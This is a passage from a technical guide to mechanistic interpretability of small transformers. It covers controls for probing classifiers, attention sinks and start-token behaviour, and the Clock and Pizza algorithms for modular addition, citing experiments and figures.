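*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) shows why it matters whether a test holds out tokens. Its classifiers distinguished function words, such as pronouns and prepositions, from content words, such as nouns and verbs, using only measures of how the geometry around each token's vector changes from layer to layer. They reached an F1 score of 0.878, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.389 for shuffled features. The paper concludes that this geometry encodes grammatical role without access to the word's identity. But function words are few and frequent, so a random split of tokens almost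 certainly puts the same words in the training and test sets. The classifier may have learned to recognize the geometry of "the", and shuffling the features would not rule that out.

Hewitt and Liang introduced a stricter comparison in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 97% on the real labels and 95% on the random ones has a selectivity of 2 points, so most of its success could come from memorizing a label for each word.

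This control is weak for testing function because its labels depend only on a token's identity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a control task labels "love" as either a noun or a verb, never both. But a minus sign needs one label when it means subtraction and another when it marks a negative number. A better control for roles is to shuffle the real role labels among occurrences of the same token. If the probe does equally well on the shuffled labels, it isn't detecting the role.

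A probe for a token's role may also be reading only its position, for example if the first operand is always at position 1. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had a similar problem when it used probes to predict whether patching in a given hidden state would succeed, because success was more common at earlier positions. One of its controls shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1. This control doesn't work in an arithmetic model where position completely determines role, because all tokens at a given position have the same label. The analyst has to vary the format instead, for example by adding random padding.

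The probes in *To See or To Please* (2026) pass a random-label test. They predict whether a model that processes text and images has received an image, with at least 99% accuracy at the best layers. With random labels on 1,000 samples of the same kind of activations, accuracy on held-out data did not exceed 53% at any layer of the three models.

Even a probe that passes such tests may detect information that is present without training. In an untrained one-layer transformer, random attention mixes the operator into the vector at the digit's position, so a probe could recover the flag. A wide random MLP may also make the signed digit linearly readable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller. In *Interpreting GFlowNets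 for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes decoded every tested chemical property almost as well from a random network as from the trained one. The largest gain from training was 0.036.

A comparison with shuffled labels would not have revealed this. *PhysSAE* (2026) explains that this comparison is too weak for quantities that vary smoothly with the input, because shuffling destroys the smoothness. Every quantity tested in its physics networks easily passed the shuffled-label test, so the paper used untrained networks as a stricter comparison.

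A probe with its own hidden layer doesn't help locate the separation, because it could learn the two-neuron gate from v and f. It would then decode the signed digit before the MLP has computed it. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compares the selectivity of linear and nonlinear probes for this reason. If the nonlinear probe is less selective, its extra capacity is probably fitting spurious patterns.

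Cluster plots have the same weakness as probes, in a milder form. A straight line can split 14 points on a flat plot into two groups in only 91 of the 8,191 possible ways, so a clean split between classes chosen beforehand is some evidence. But 14 vectors have 13 principal components, the directions along which they vary most, which give 78 possible pairs to plot. An analyst who looks through all the pairs, or chooses the classes after seeing the plot, can find convincing clusters for many arbitrary groupings.

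### When attention sorts the tokens first

In some trained models, attention sorts the tokens and the MLP processes all its inputs in the same way. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?, with addition modulo 59. The model has one head per layer and an MLP only in the second layer. In the first layer, attention copies the name of each variable to the number assigned to it, and copies the operands to the = token. In the second layer, the = token attends to the numbers to be added, whether they appear directly or through a variable.

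The MLP receives nearly the same vector for b + 4 with b = 3 as for 3 + 4. Exoo and colleagues also isolated the path from the two numbers through the second head's OV circuit and the MLP to the output. Given only the two numbers, this path produced the right sum for 99.94% of all pairs. So the MLP doesn't have to distinguish variables from constants, since attention has already replaced each variable with its value. This detailed analysis covers one training run.

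Linear probes failed to predict the model's answer from the vector entering this MLP but succeeded after the MLP. The input vector already contained the necessary information, since the MLP computed the answer from it. As *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, a negative result shows only that a linear probe can't read the property at that point.

*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) reports another case in a transformer that applies newly defined functions to symbols. The transformer's attention heads keep a symbol's place in the function separate from its identity, and use the place to position the symbol in the output. The paper analyses only the attention heads, so the MLPs may also play a part.

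### Sorting numbers for multiplication

*Multiplication Beyond Groups* studies a one-layer transformer that multiplies two numbers modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. Multiplying by a number that shares a factor with 165 can't be undone. With the smaller modulus 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both give 12. The paper sorts the numbers by their greatest common divisor with 165 into eight classes, from the 80 numbers that share no factor with 165 down to 0 alone. The operands' classes determine the product's class. For example, 6 shares the factor 3 with 165, 10 shares the factor 5, and their product, 60, shares both.

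Within each class, multiplication can be undone. Modulo 15, the numbers 3, 6, 9 and 12 form a class in which 6 acts as 1, because multiplying any of them by 6 leaves it unchanged. The researchers propose that the model first finds the class of the product and then scores each candidate in that class. In effect, it multiplies the product by the candidate's inverse and checks whether the result is the number that acts as 1. For 4 × 3 = 12, the candidate 12 has the inverse 3, and 12 × 3 = 36, which is 6 modulo 15, so the candidate matches the product.

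The embedding already reflects the classes. Fewer than 20% of the principal components account for 95% of the variation within each class, and equally large random sets of numbers need substantially more. This comparison is necessary because small sets always need few components. In the attention layer, the weight that head 0 gives to the first operand changes at the boundaries between classes, while the other three heads show finer patterns within them. The MLP neurons' activations follow both the boundaries and the finer patterns.

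The embedding sorts tokens by identity rather than function, because 10 belongs to the same class whether it is the first or the second operand. Only the product's class depends on both tokens. The researchers argue that the MLP must combine the operands because it is the network's only nonlinear component. But softmax makes attention nonlinear too, and head 0's weights depend on both operands, so some of the combining could happen there.

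The proposed scoring rule explains 71.2% to 99.4% of the variation in the logits, depending on the classes of the operands. The fit is worst when both operands come from the largest class. The researchers describe all their evidence as correlational because they haven't yet removed or patched any component.

Their MLP-only model, described earlier, succeeds at the task without head 0's sorting, so the task doesn't require it. The researchers think the model can do without attention because it receives the two operands' embeddings side by side. Each of its 512 neurons therefore has separate weights for the first and second operands. The full transformer may still depend on head 0's sorting. Swapping head 0's attention weights between problems from different classes would test this.

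## Explaining behaviour on start and operator tokens

Many heads in trained transformers put most of their attention on the start token, which carries no information about the input. The vector at that position may also contain a few very large entries. At a + or = token, the model may predict a digit with high confidence although no digit belongs there. These behaviours often have simple explanations, and ruling those out before looking for a hidden computation saves work.

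An attention sink is a position that receives much attention although its content seems irrelevant. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) traces the name to work on running language models efficiently over long texts. In that work, a model's prediction error jumped by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens dropped out of its memory, and keeping four initial tokens prevented this.

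### Positions that the loss ignores

The loss mask determines which positions count towards the loss. Suppose a model reads 5 + 3 = and the loss covers only the answer, which the model gives at the = position. Training then never penalises the model's output at +. The same MLP and unembedding run at both positions, and training has made them turn the vectors at = into confident answers. If the model predicts 7 with 95% probability at +, this is a by-product of that training and needs no further explanation.

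The same output would be surprising if the loss did cover the + position. The next token is the second operand, and if that is a random digit, the best prediction gives each digit a probability of 10%. A confident prediction would suggest poor training or a pattern in the data that the analyst has missed. If the loss covers the start token, the best output there is the frequency with which each token comes first in the training data.

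An unscored position can still affect the answer, because later positions can attend to it. In a one-layer model, attention reads the residual stream as it enters the layer, so later positions can get only the token and position embeddings from +. Whatever attention and the MLP write at + affects only the logits at +. An analyst can therefore ignore all neuron activity at an unscored + in a one-layer model, but only the last layer's activity there in a deeper model.

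### A fixed start token adds a fixed vector

Under a causal mask, the start token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is always 1. If every sequence opens with the same token, the vector entering the first layer at that position is the same for every input. Attention and the MLP then receive nothing that varies at that position, so the vector leaving the layer is also the same for every input, as it is at every later layer.

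Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, makes this point about the first token, but slightly overstates it by saying that attention never updates that token. Other tokens can't change the first token, but each head still adds the token's own OV output, which is constant.

Write c for this constant, W_O W_V h_0. A head's output at position i is then

A_i0 c + Σ_{j≥1} A_ij W_O W_V h_j

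If the attention weight A_i0 is the same for every input, the start token adds a constant vector, like a bias. If the weight varies, the start token adds a varying amount of the same vector, and the weights on all other tokens shrink as its weight grows. So a head can convey information about the input by attending to the start token, but only through the value of A_i0. Some counting models do this, as a later worked example shows.

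To check this argument on a model, the analyst can record the vector at the start position after each sublayer and compute its variance across inputs, which should be zero apart from rounding. If it isn't, likely causes are a faulty mask, padding before the start token, or dropout (random zeroing of activations) left on. The variance of A_i0 then shows whether the start token acts as a constant bias. Replacing the start token's vector with its mean over inputs is not a useful test, because the vector is the same for every input and the replacement leaves it unchanged.

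The argument doesn't apply to models without a causal mask, such as most image transformers. In a causal model whose sequences start with an ordinary token instead of a fixed one, the vector at the first position depends on that token but not on later ones.

### Heads with nothing to fetch

A head's attention weights must sum to one, but the head can still add almost nothing to the residual stream by attending to a start token whose OV output is close to zero. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a language model. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. In the paper's example, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

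On some tasks, softmax attention has to focus on the start token. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this for a task with one trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of all tokens so far, excluding the start token. At every other position, it has to output zero. All tokens except the start token contain random numbers. The main theorem covers a model with a single attention head and no MLP. As the model's worst error approaches zero, the weight on the start token approaches 1 at every non-trigger position, for almost all inputs.

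The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some non-trigger position the head puts a noticeable share of its attention weight on ordinary tokens. The output there has to be near zero, so the OV circuit must map those tokens almost to zero. But the head uses the same OV circuit at the trigger, where the same tokens have to count towards the average. Two sequences that differ only in such a token would get almost the same output at the trigger, although their correct averages differ.

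Ran-Milo also trained models on sequences of 16 tokens. A one-layer model put nearly all its attention on the start token at every non-trigger position. With ReLU in place of softmax, the attention weights no longer have to sum to one, and the model solved the task with almost no attention to the start token. For deeper models, the theory guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. In a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head had no sink, while others had strong ones.

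These theorems cover attention-only models. An MLP offers another way to produce the zeros, using a gate like the one in the previous section. Let a head compute the average m at every position without attending to the start token, and let f be 1 at the trigger and 0 elsewhere. For each entry of m, two neurons can compute

ReLU(−m − Cf) − ReLU(m − Cf)

where C is larger than any possible average. Away from the trigger, this equals −m and cancels what attention wrote. At the trigger it is zero, so the average remains. In a full transformer, either sublayer could therefore do the switching off, and only an analysis of the trained model can tell which one does.

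### Testing whether a sink does nothing

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested a learned sink by changing its value vector and attention weights separately. They trained a single attention head, with no MLP, on sequences of 32 positions. The head had to add nothing to the residual stream for some tokens and cancel the token's vector for the rest. The loss ignored token 0, which was the same in every sequence.

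Tokens that needed no update put 99.29% of their attention on token 0, while tokens that needed one put 1.22% there. Token 0's OV output had an average length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens. The table gives the mean squared error after each change to the trained model.

| Change | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Token 0's value set to zero | 0.019 |
| Token 0's value taken from another input | 0.019 |
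| Token 0's value replaced with an ordinary token's | 0.500 |
| Attention to token 0 blocked and the other weights rescaled | 0.144 |

Swapping in token 0's value from another input could not change anything, because that value never varies. Swapping in an ordinary token's value shows that attention to token 0 can have a large effect if there is something to copy. It normally doesn't because token 0's own OV output is so small.

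For the last row, Fesser and colleagues set the weight on token 0 to zero and divided every other weight by 1 − A_i0, so the weights still summed to one. Removing the weight without rescaling is the same as setting the value to zero. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the start token, 0.06 on a 5 and 0.04 on a 3. It copies digits as plain numbers and copies nothing from the start token, so its output is 0.06 × 5 + 0.04 × 3 = 0.42. Removing the start token's weight leaves the output at 0.42 without rescaling, but raises it to 4.2 with rescaling. If only the rescaled version does damage, the start token matters because it keeps weight away from other tokens. If both versions do damage, the model may also need the vector it copies from the start token.

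A short OV output can still matter when its attention weight is high. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the value vectors of sink tokens in language models often point against those of content tokens, and argues that they suppress weak, noisy contributions. Suppose a digit's OV output is 0.9 with an attention weight of 0.1, and the start token's is −0.1 with a weight of 0.9. The start token's output is nine times smaller, but the weighted outputs are 0.09 and −0.09, so they cancel. The analyst should therefore compare outputs weighted by attention, and check their directions as well as their lengths.

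### Operator positions that hold results

An operator position can collect information in one layer and make it available to later positions in the next, which requires at least two layers. In 3 + 2 − 4 =, the minus sign comes after both 3 and 2, so its position could hold their sum, 5, by the time the second layer reads it. Operators are convenient for this because they often occur at predictable positions and don't represent numbers themselves.

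An operator position can also be the answer position. In modular addition, for example, the model combines the two operands at the = token. In the variable-assignment model described earlier, Exoo and colleagues found that attention from the = token favours the position embeddings at positions 13 and 14, which hold the operands of the final addition. The model therefore locates these operands at least partly by their place in the sequence.

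Intermediate results also occur in language models. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) applied the unembedding to the residual stream of Llama 3.2 3B partway through the model. For 2,799 of 4,401 prompts (63.6%), the intermediate result of the expression became the top-ranked token somewhere between layers 16 and 27, always after the MLP. Yet ablating attention, especially in layers 5, 11 and 19, made intermediate results much rarer. As with direct logit attribution, reading the stream after each sublayer attributes the result to the MLP even though it also depends on attention. Finding where a model stores such a result requires repeating the reading at each token position.

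Information about the operator has to reach the answer position too. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that in layer 37 of a 45-layer language model, + became a confident prediction at the final position for 97.6% of addition prompts. The prediction appeared after attention but not after the MLP, which fits the idea that attention had just brought the operator there. The correct sum began to gain probability at about the same depth. The method detects only what the unembedding can read, so the operator could have arrived earlier in another form.

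The analyst can test for storage by replacing an operator's vector with its mean over all inputs before a later layer reads it. If accuracy doesn't change, later positions probably don't need any input-specific information from that operator. Swapping the vector between two inputs can then show what it holds. If the minus sign in 3 + 2 − 4 = holds the first sum, giving it the vector from 1 + 2 − 4 = should change the answer from 1 to −1. Both interventions affect the keys as well as the values, so the analyst should also try them with the attention pattern held fixed.

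Fesser and colleagues show why a swap is more informative than removal. In their second task, every token had to add a rotated copy of one token selected by its content. The two-layer model they tested put over 90% of its attention on the selected token in both layers. Setting that token's value to zero in the first layer raised the error from 0.05 to 4.37, and doing so in the second layer raised it to 3.07. This might suggest that both layers deliver the copy.

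They then swapped in the selected token's value from another input and measured how far the output was from the other input's correct answer. In the second layer, the swap cut this distance from 1.91 to 0.23. In the first layer, it only cut the distance to 1.87. So the second layer delivers the copy, while the first does something else that the model needs. In another solution they show for the same task, the first layer delivers the copy, so the roles can differ between trained models.

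Fesser and colleagues call this kind of sink a broadcast because one position sends the same vector to many others. In a causal model, that vector is constant across inputs if it comes from a fixed start token, but it can carry information about earlier tokens if it comes from an operator position.

### Training with and without a start token

Removing the start token from a trained model can give a very different result from training a model without one. Barbero and colleagues trained language models with about 120 million parameters and counted the heads that gave the first position an average attention weight above 0.3.

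| Training | Input when tested | Heads with a sink (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token always first | Start token and text | 90.84 | 2.69 |
| Start token always first | Text only | 0.05 | 7.56 |
| No fixed start token | Text only | 65.15 | 2.70 |

The model trained with a start token depends heavily on it. But the model trained without one predicts text just as well, and most of its heads use whatever token comes first as an attention sink. Removing the start token from the first model alone might therefore wrongly suggest that language modelling needs one.

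Sinks seem to be tied more closely to a particular token in some models than in others. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that models in which the start token stays visible throughout training can rebuild the sink at the first position in their earliest layers, without the start token's embedding. This conflicts with the 0.05% that Barbero and colleagues measured. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), however, moved the start token to position 16 in Llama 3.2 3B, and it still acted as a sink there from layer 1 on.

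In small models, a start token can also make the first few predictions easier. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict flips of coins with different biases. Each sequence came from a single coin, so the model had to estimate the bias from the flips so far. Without a start token, neither their two-layer nor their five-layer model fitted the first few positions even approximately. They attribute the improvement with a start token to the token acting as an attention sink and having its own OV output.

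These models would struggle without a start token. Their rotary embeddings don't add position information to the residual stream, so if every coin flip so far is a 1, all positions have identical vectors. Attention takes a weighted average of these vectors, which is the same vector however many there are, so the model has to make the same prediction after one flip as after ten. If all biases are equally likely, the right probability of another 1 is 2/3 after a single 1 and 11/12 after ten.

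A start token removes the problem. Suppose a head gives it twice the weight of a flip and copies ½ from it, while copying 1 from each 1 and 0 from each 0. After n flips with k ones, the head's output is

(k + 2 × ½) / (n + 2) = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

which is exactly the right probability. The trained models may do something else, but the example shows that a start token can be useful without containing any information about the input.

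Identical vectors probably also explain another result in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. When a sequence repeated a single word, none of the five language models tested had a sink at the first position. Inserting one different word brought the sink back in several of them. In Llama 2 7B, the share of heads with a sink rose from zero to between 68% and 80%. The paper attributes this to the first token's value, which attention never mixes with those of other tokens.

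### A checklist for start and operator tokens

All of these tests are cheap in a small model. The cheapest come first, and their results often make the later ones unnecessary.

| Test | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Check the loss mask | Position is unscored | Its own logits need no explanation |
| Measure the vector's variance across inputs | Zero | The position stores nothing about the input |
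| Measure the variance of attention to it | Also zero | It acts as a constant bias |
| Compare its weighted OV output with those of other tokens | Close to zero | Attention to it adds almost nothing |
| Remove its weight, with and without rescaling the others | Only rescaling does damage | It keeps attention away from other tokens |
| Replace its vector with the mean | Accuracy falls | Later positions use what it holds about the input |
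| Retrain without the token | Accuracy is unchanged | The task doesn't need it |

### How GPT-2 builds its sink

None of these tests shows how a model directs attention to the first position. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced this in GPT-2 Small, which has learned position vectors and adds a bias b_Q to every query. The attention score for position j therefore includes the term

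b_Q · (W_K h_j)

This term doesn't depend on the query position, so it shifts the score of position j by the same amount for every query. In most of the deeper layers, it is unusually large for the first position, because the first layer's MLP turns the first position vector into one with three enormous entries. The key matrices and query biases of later layers are most sensitive to those entries.

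Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the account by changing one part at a time, using 300 samples of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. The table gives the average attention from tokens in the second half of a sample to the first position.

| Change | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 0.017 |
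| Position signals swapped between positions 1 and 2, as processed by the MLP | 0.035 |
| The same swap with the raw position vectors | 0.557 |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| All MLPs skipped | 0.283 |
| Key weights for the three large entries set to zero | 0.367 |
| Key weights for three random entries set to zero | 0.563 |

If each token spread its attention evenly, the first position would get about 0.034. By that baseline, swapping the processed position signals removes GPT-2's attention sink completely, while deleting the first token's embedding has almost no effect. The sink therefore depends on the position, not on the token there. Skipping every MLP is a weaker test because it disrupts much else in the model.

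No single part of this mechanism is required for a sink to form. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also form in models without query biases, without MLPs or without position embeddings. They explain how GPT-2 produces its sink but not what the sink is for.

An attention pattern can thus depend on an MLP in an earlier layer. In a one-layer model, the MLP comes after attention, so it can't help build a sink. The high score has to come from the start token's embedding and position vector, together with the query and key weights. If the model has no query bias, any part of the reading position's vector that is the same for every input, such as the embedding of the = token, can take the place of a query bias.

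### Where the explanations compete

Barbero and colleagues propose a broader purpose for sinks. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. Attending to the start token slows this mixing. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model without the start token.

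But removing the start token may break a model that relies on it, as the rise in loss from 2.69 to 7.56 showed in their experiment. That damage could explain the wider spread.

Their comparisons between models avoid this problem. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B had a sink, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. In small language models trained on the same amount of text, sinks hardly formed when training sequences were 128 tokens long, but became common with longer ones. Both trends fit the mixing account, since mixing grows with depth and sequence length. But the Llama models differ in more than depth, so comparing training sequence lengths is the cleaner test.

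The idea that sinks protect against mixing fits well with the idea that they let heads do nothing, because it explains why a deep model would need many idle heads. But if protection against mixing were the only reason for sinks, a one-layer model with short sequences should have none. Ran-Milo found strong sinks with 16 tokens, and Fesser and colleagues found them with 32. Both had chosen tasks that required a head to do nothing at some positions. For a sink in a small algorithmic model, an idle head or a constant bias is therefore a better first guess than protection against mixing.

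If sinks exist only because softmax weights must sum to one, they should disappear once heads have another way to do nothing. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal to add a constant to the softmax denominator so that all weights can approach zero. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tried a learnable sink for the same purpose. The learnable sink absorbed most of the sink-like attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. This is only weak evidence against the softmax explanation, because a head can do nothing equally well with either sink, so training may still produce first-token sinks.

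Gating lets a model scale down a head's output directly. In the image transformers that Fesser and colleagues trained, gating reduced the average number of do-nothing sinks per image from 0.25 to zero but raised the number of broadcast-like sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. So the softmax constraint can account for the do-nothing sinks but not for all sinks.

In separate tests on image models trained by others, replacing a broadcast-like sink's value with one from another image changed the output much less than replacing it with an ordinary token's value. These sinks therefore seem to add mostly the same vector for every image, much as a fixed start token does, although image models have no causal mask to guarantee this.

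Sources disagree about whether sinks occur without softmax attention. Ran-Milo, citing earlier work, says they don't appear in models based on Mamba, an architecture that carries information forward in a running state instead of using softmax attention. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that the first token dominates in Mamba too, increasingly so in later layers. Mamba has no softmax weights, so the study measures sinks differently, and the two claims may not be about the same thing.

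## Worked example: modular addition

Modular addition is a standard test case for this kind of analysis. The model reads two numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Trained models usually solve it by multiplying sines and cosines, and researchers disagree about which sublayer does the multiplying.

### Addition as rotation

A clock face adds modulo 12. Each hour is 30 degrees further round than the last, so adding 3 means turning by 90 degrees, and going past 12 starts the count again. For a modulus p, the number a gets the angle wa, where

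w = 2πk / p

and the whole number k is the frequency. Two sums that differ by p get the same angle, so the circle takes care of the remainder.

The network doesn't store the angle itself. It stores the point's coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and has to find the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each candidate answer c the logit

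cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

For 1 + 3 modulo 12 with k = 1, the two points are (0.87, 0.5) and (0, 1). The first formula gives 0.87 × 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5 and the second gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87. These are the coordinates of the point at 120 degrees, the angle for 4. The logit is 1 for 4, 0.87 for 3 and 5, and −1 for 10, which is on the opposite side of the circle from 4.

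| Step | Operation | Where it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a and b into coordinates | Table lookup | Embedding |
| Bring both to the answer position | Moving information | Attention |
| Multiply a's coordinates by b's | Nonlinear | Attention, the MLP or both |
| Compare the result with each c | Linear | W_U W_out |

The last step is linear because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, which the weights can store. The multiplication is the only step that could happen in either the attention layer or the MLP. Attention can multiply because a head's output is an attention weight times a copied vector, and both can depend on the operands. The MLP can approximate the product with its nonlinearity.

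### A trained model with five frequencies

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The input is a, b and an = token. The model has four heads, 512 ReLU neurons, a residual stream 128 numbers wide and no LayerNorm. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorized these pairs first and got the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay known as grokking.

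The model mainly uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer's logit would be only slightly higher than those of some wrong answers. The table shows the logits that three of these frequencies give to the right answer and to answers off by 8 and 16.

| Error in c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
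| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | −0.42 | −0.41 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | −0.65 | 1.30 |

Four more runs from different random starts led to the same algorithm, with three or four frequencies each.

The steps are easiest to locate by working back from the output. Nanda and colleagues removed the direct path from the residual stream entering the MLP to the unembedding, so only the MLP's output determined the logits. Accuracy didn't change, and the loss stayed below one millionth. Measured by direct effect on the logits, the MLP therefore contributes almost everything. This doesn't show that the MLP did the multiplying, since the last component to write to the stream can have a large direct effect wherever the multiplying happened.

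The map from neurons to logits, W_U W_out, consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies w. Along these directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations, so the products are already present in the ReLU's output. Keeping only these ten directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing. A weighted sum of five cosines of w(a + b − c) explains 95% of the variance in the logits, though a good average fit can hide local distortions.

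The attention heads almost ignore the = token, so each divides its weight between a and b. A head's weight on a is close to

½ + α (cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β (sin(wa) − sin(wb))

with a single frequency per head. Heads 0 and 2 use frequencies 35 and 52, and each copies mainly the same frequency from the operands. Multiplying the weight by the copied vector then gives second-degree terms such as cos(wa) cos(wb).

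Heads 1 and 3 have nearly identical OV circuits, which copy all five frequencies, but their attention patterns are opposite. When one puts 0.7 of its weight on a, the other puts about 0.3 there. Together they output

0.7 v(a) + 0.3 v(b) + 0.3 v(a) + 0.7 v(b) = v(a) + v(b)

where v is the copied vector. The variation in the weights cancels, leaving a plain sum. Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, keeps the embeddings small and that the model uses these two heads to enlarge them.

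This implies that attention supplies products at only two of the five frequencies. At frequencies 14, 41 and 42, the MLP receives little more than separate waves in a and in b, so it must compute those products itself.

Even at the other two frequencies, attention can't do everything. Suppose a head copies (cos(wa), sin(wa)) and its weight on a is ½ + γ(cos(wa) − cos(wb)). Its output is the average of the two copied vectors plus

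2γ sin²(w(a − b)/2) × (1 − cos(w(a + b)), −sin(w(a + b)))

The second part contains the coordinates of the sum, but its size depends on the difference between a and b. It vanishes when a = b, whatever the attention pattern, because dividing attention between two copies of the same vector returns that vector. For sums such as 5 + 5, the MLP therefore has to double the angle.

In the paper's ablations, setting the heads' outputs to zero raised the loss to 24.3, and removing the part of the residual stream that bypasses attention raised it to 19.1. At the = position, that part is the same for every input and acts only as a bias, so the second increase is not evidence that it carries information about the operands. Mean ablation would have left the loss unchanged, because it replaces the part with its average over inputs, which is the same vector.

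### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed how an MLP can do the multiplication on its own. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. They call the algorithm described above the Clock, and the one they found in the constant-attention model the Pizza.

With constant attention, the MLP works mainly from the sum of the two embeddings. The average of two points on the unit circle at angles wa and wb lies at distance |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre, either at angle w(a + b)/2 or directly opposite. The averages for all pairs with the same sum therefore fall on one line through the centre. The MLP has to double the angle of that line to find the answer, and absolute values are enough for this because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

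For 1 + 3 modulo 12, the average of the two points is (x, y) = (0.43, 0.75), at 60 degrees. The MLP computes

|x| − |y| = −0.32

(|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2 = 0.61

These are the coordinates of a point at about 117 degrees, close to the correct 120. Combining them with cos(wc) and sin(wc) as before gives logits of 0.69 for 4, 0.61 for 3 and 0.58 for 5, so the model correctly outputs 4. Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, so one frequency needs eight neurons.

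The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For 1 + 7, the average is the centre, both results are zero, and every candidate gets the same logit. The same happens for 2 + 8, although the answers differ. The Clock has no such trouble: for 1 + 7 the products give (−0.5, −0.87), which is 240 degrees, the angle of 8. In general, the Pizza's logits are approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

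while the Clock's have only the second factor. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but modulo 59 the average can still come within 0.03 of the centre.

Using several frequencies reduces the problem, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the largest circle in the constant-attention model's embeddings, accuracy fell to 32.8%, but it was 91.4% when they kept the three largest.

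The constant-attention model also contained circles with twice the frequency of its main ones. Numbers that are opposite each other on a main circle share the same point on the doubled one. In the 1 + 7 example, doubling the angles puts both numbers at 60 degrees, opposite the right answer at 240 degrees, so a minus sign in the output weights gives the right answer with no nonlinearity. These extra circles helped early in training but mattered little by the end, when removing them lowered accuracy only to 99.7%.

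### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues defined two metrics to classify trained models automatically. Write Q_abc for the logit of candidate c given the operands a and b, and E_a and E_b for the operands' embeddings. Gradient symmetricity is the average, over a sample of triples (a, b, c), of the cosine similarity between

∂Q_abc / ∂E_a and ∂Q_abc / ∂E_b

If the network uses only the sum E_a + E_b, the two gradients are identical and the metric is 100%. In an ideal Clock with one frequency, the similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs. The constant-attention model scored 99.37% and the ordinary one 33.36%. The ordinary model's score is too low for a pure Pizza but well above what a pure Clock would give.

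Distance irrelevance uses only the logits of the right answers. For each difference between the operands, one takes the standard deviation of these logits over all pairs with that difference. The metric is

(average of these standard deviations) / (standard deviation over all pairs)

A low value means that the difference between the operands largely determines how strongly the model favours the right answer, as the Pizza formula predicts. The constant-attention model scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. A high value is harder to interpret, because in an ideal Clock every right answer has the same logit and the metric would be zero divided by zero. In a real Clock, the metric depends on how the imperfections are distributed.

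To study models between the two, Zhong and colleagues replaced each attention matrix M with

αM + (1 − α)J

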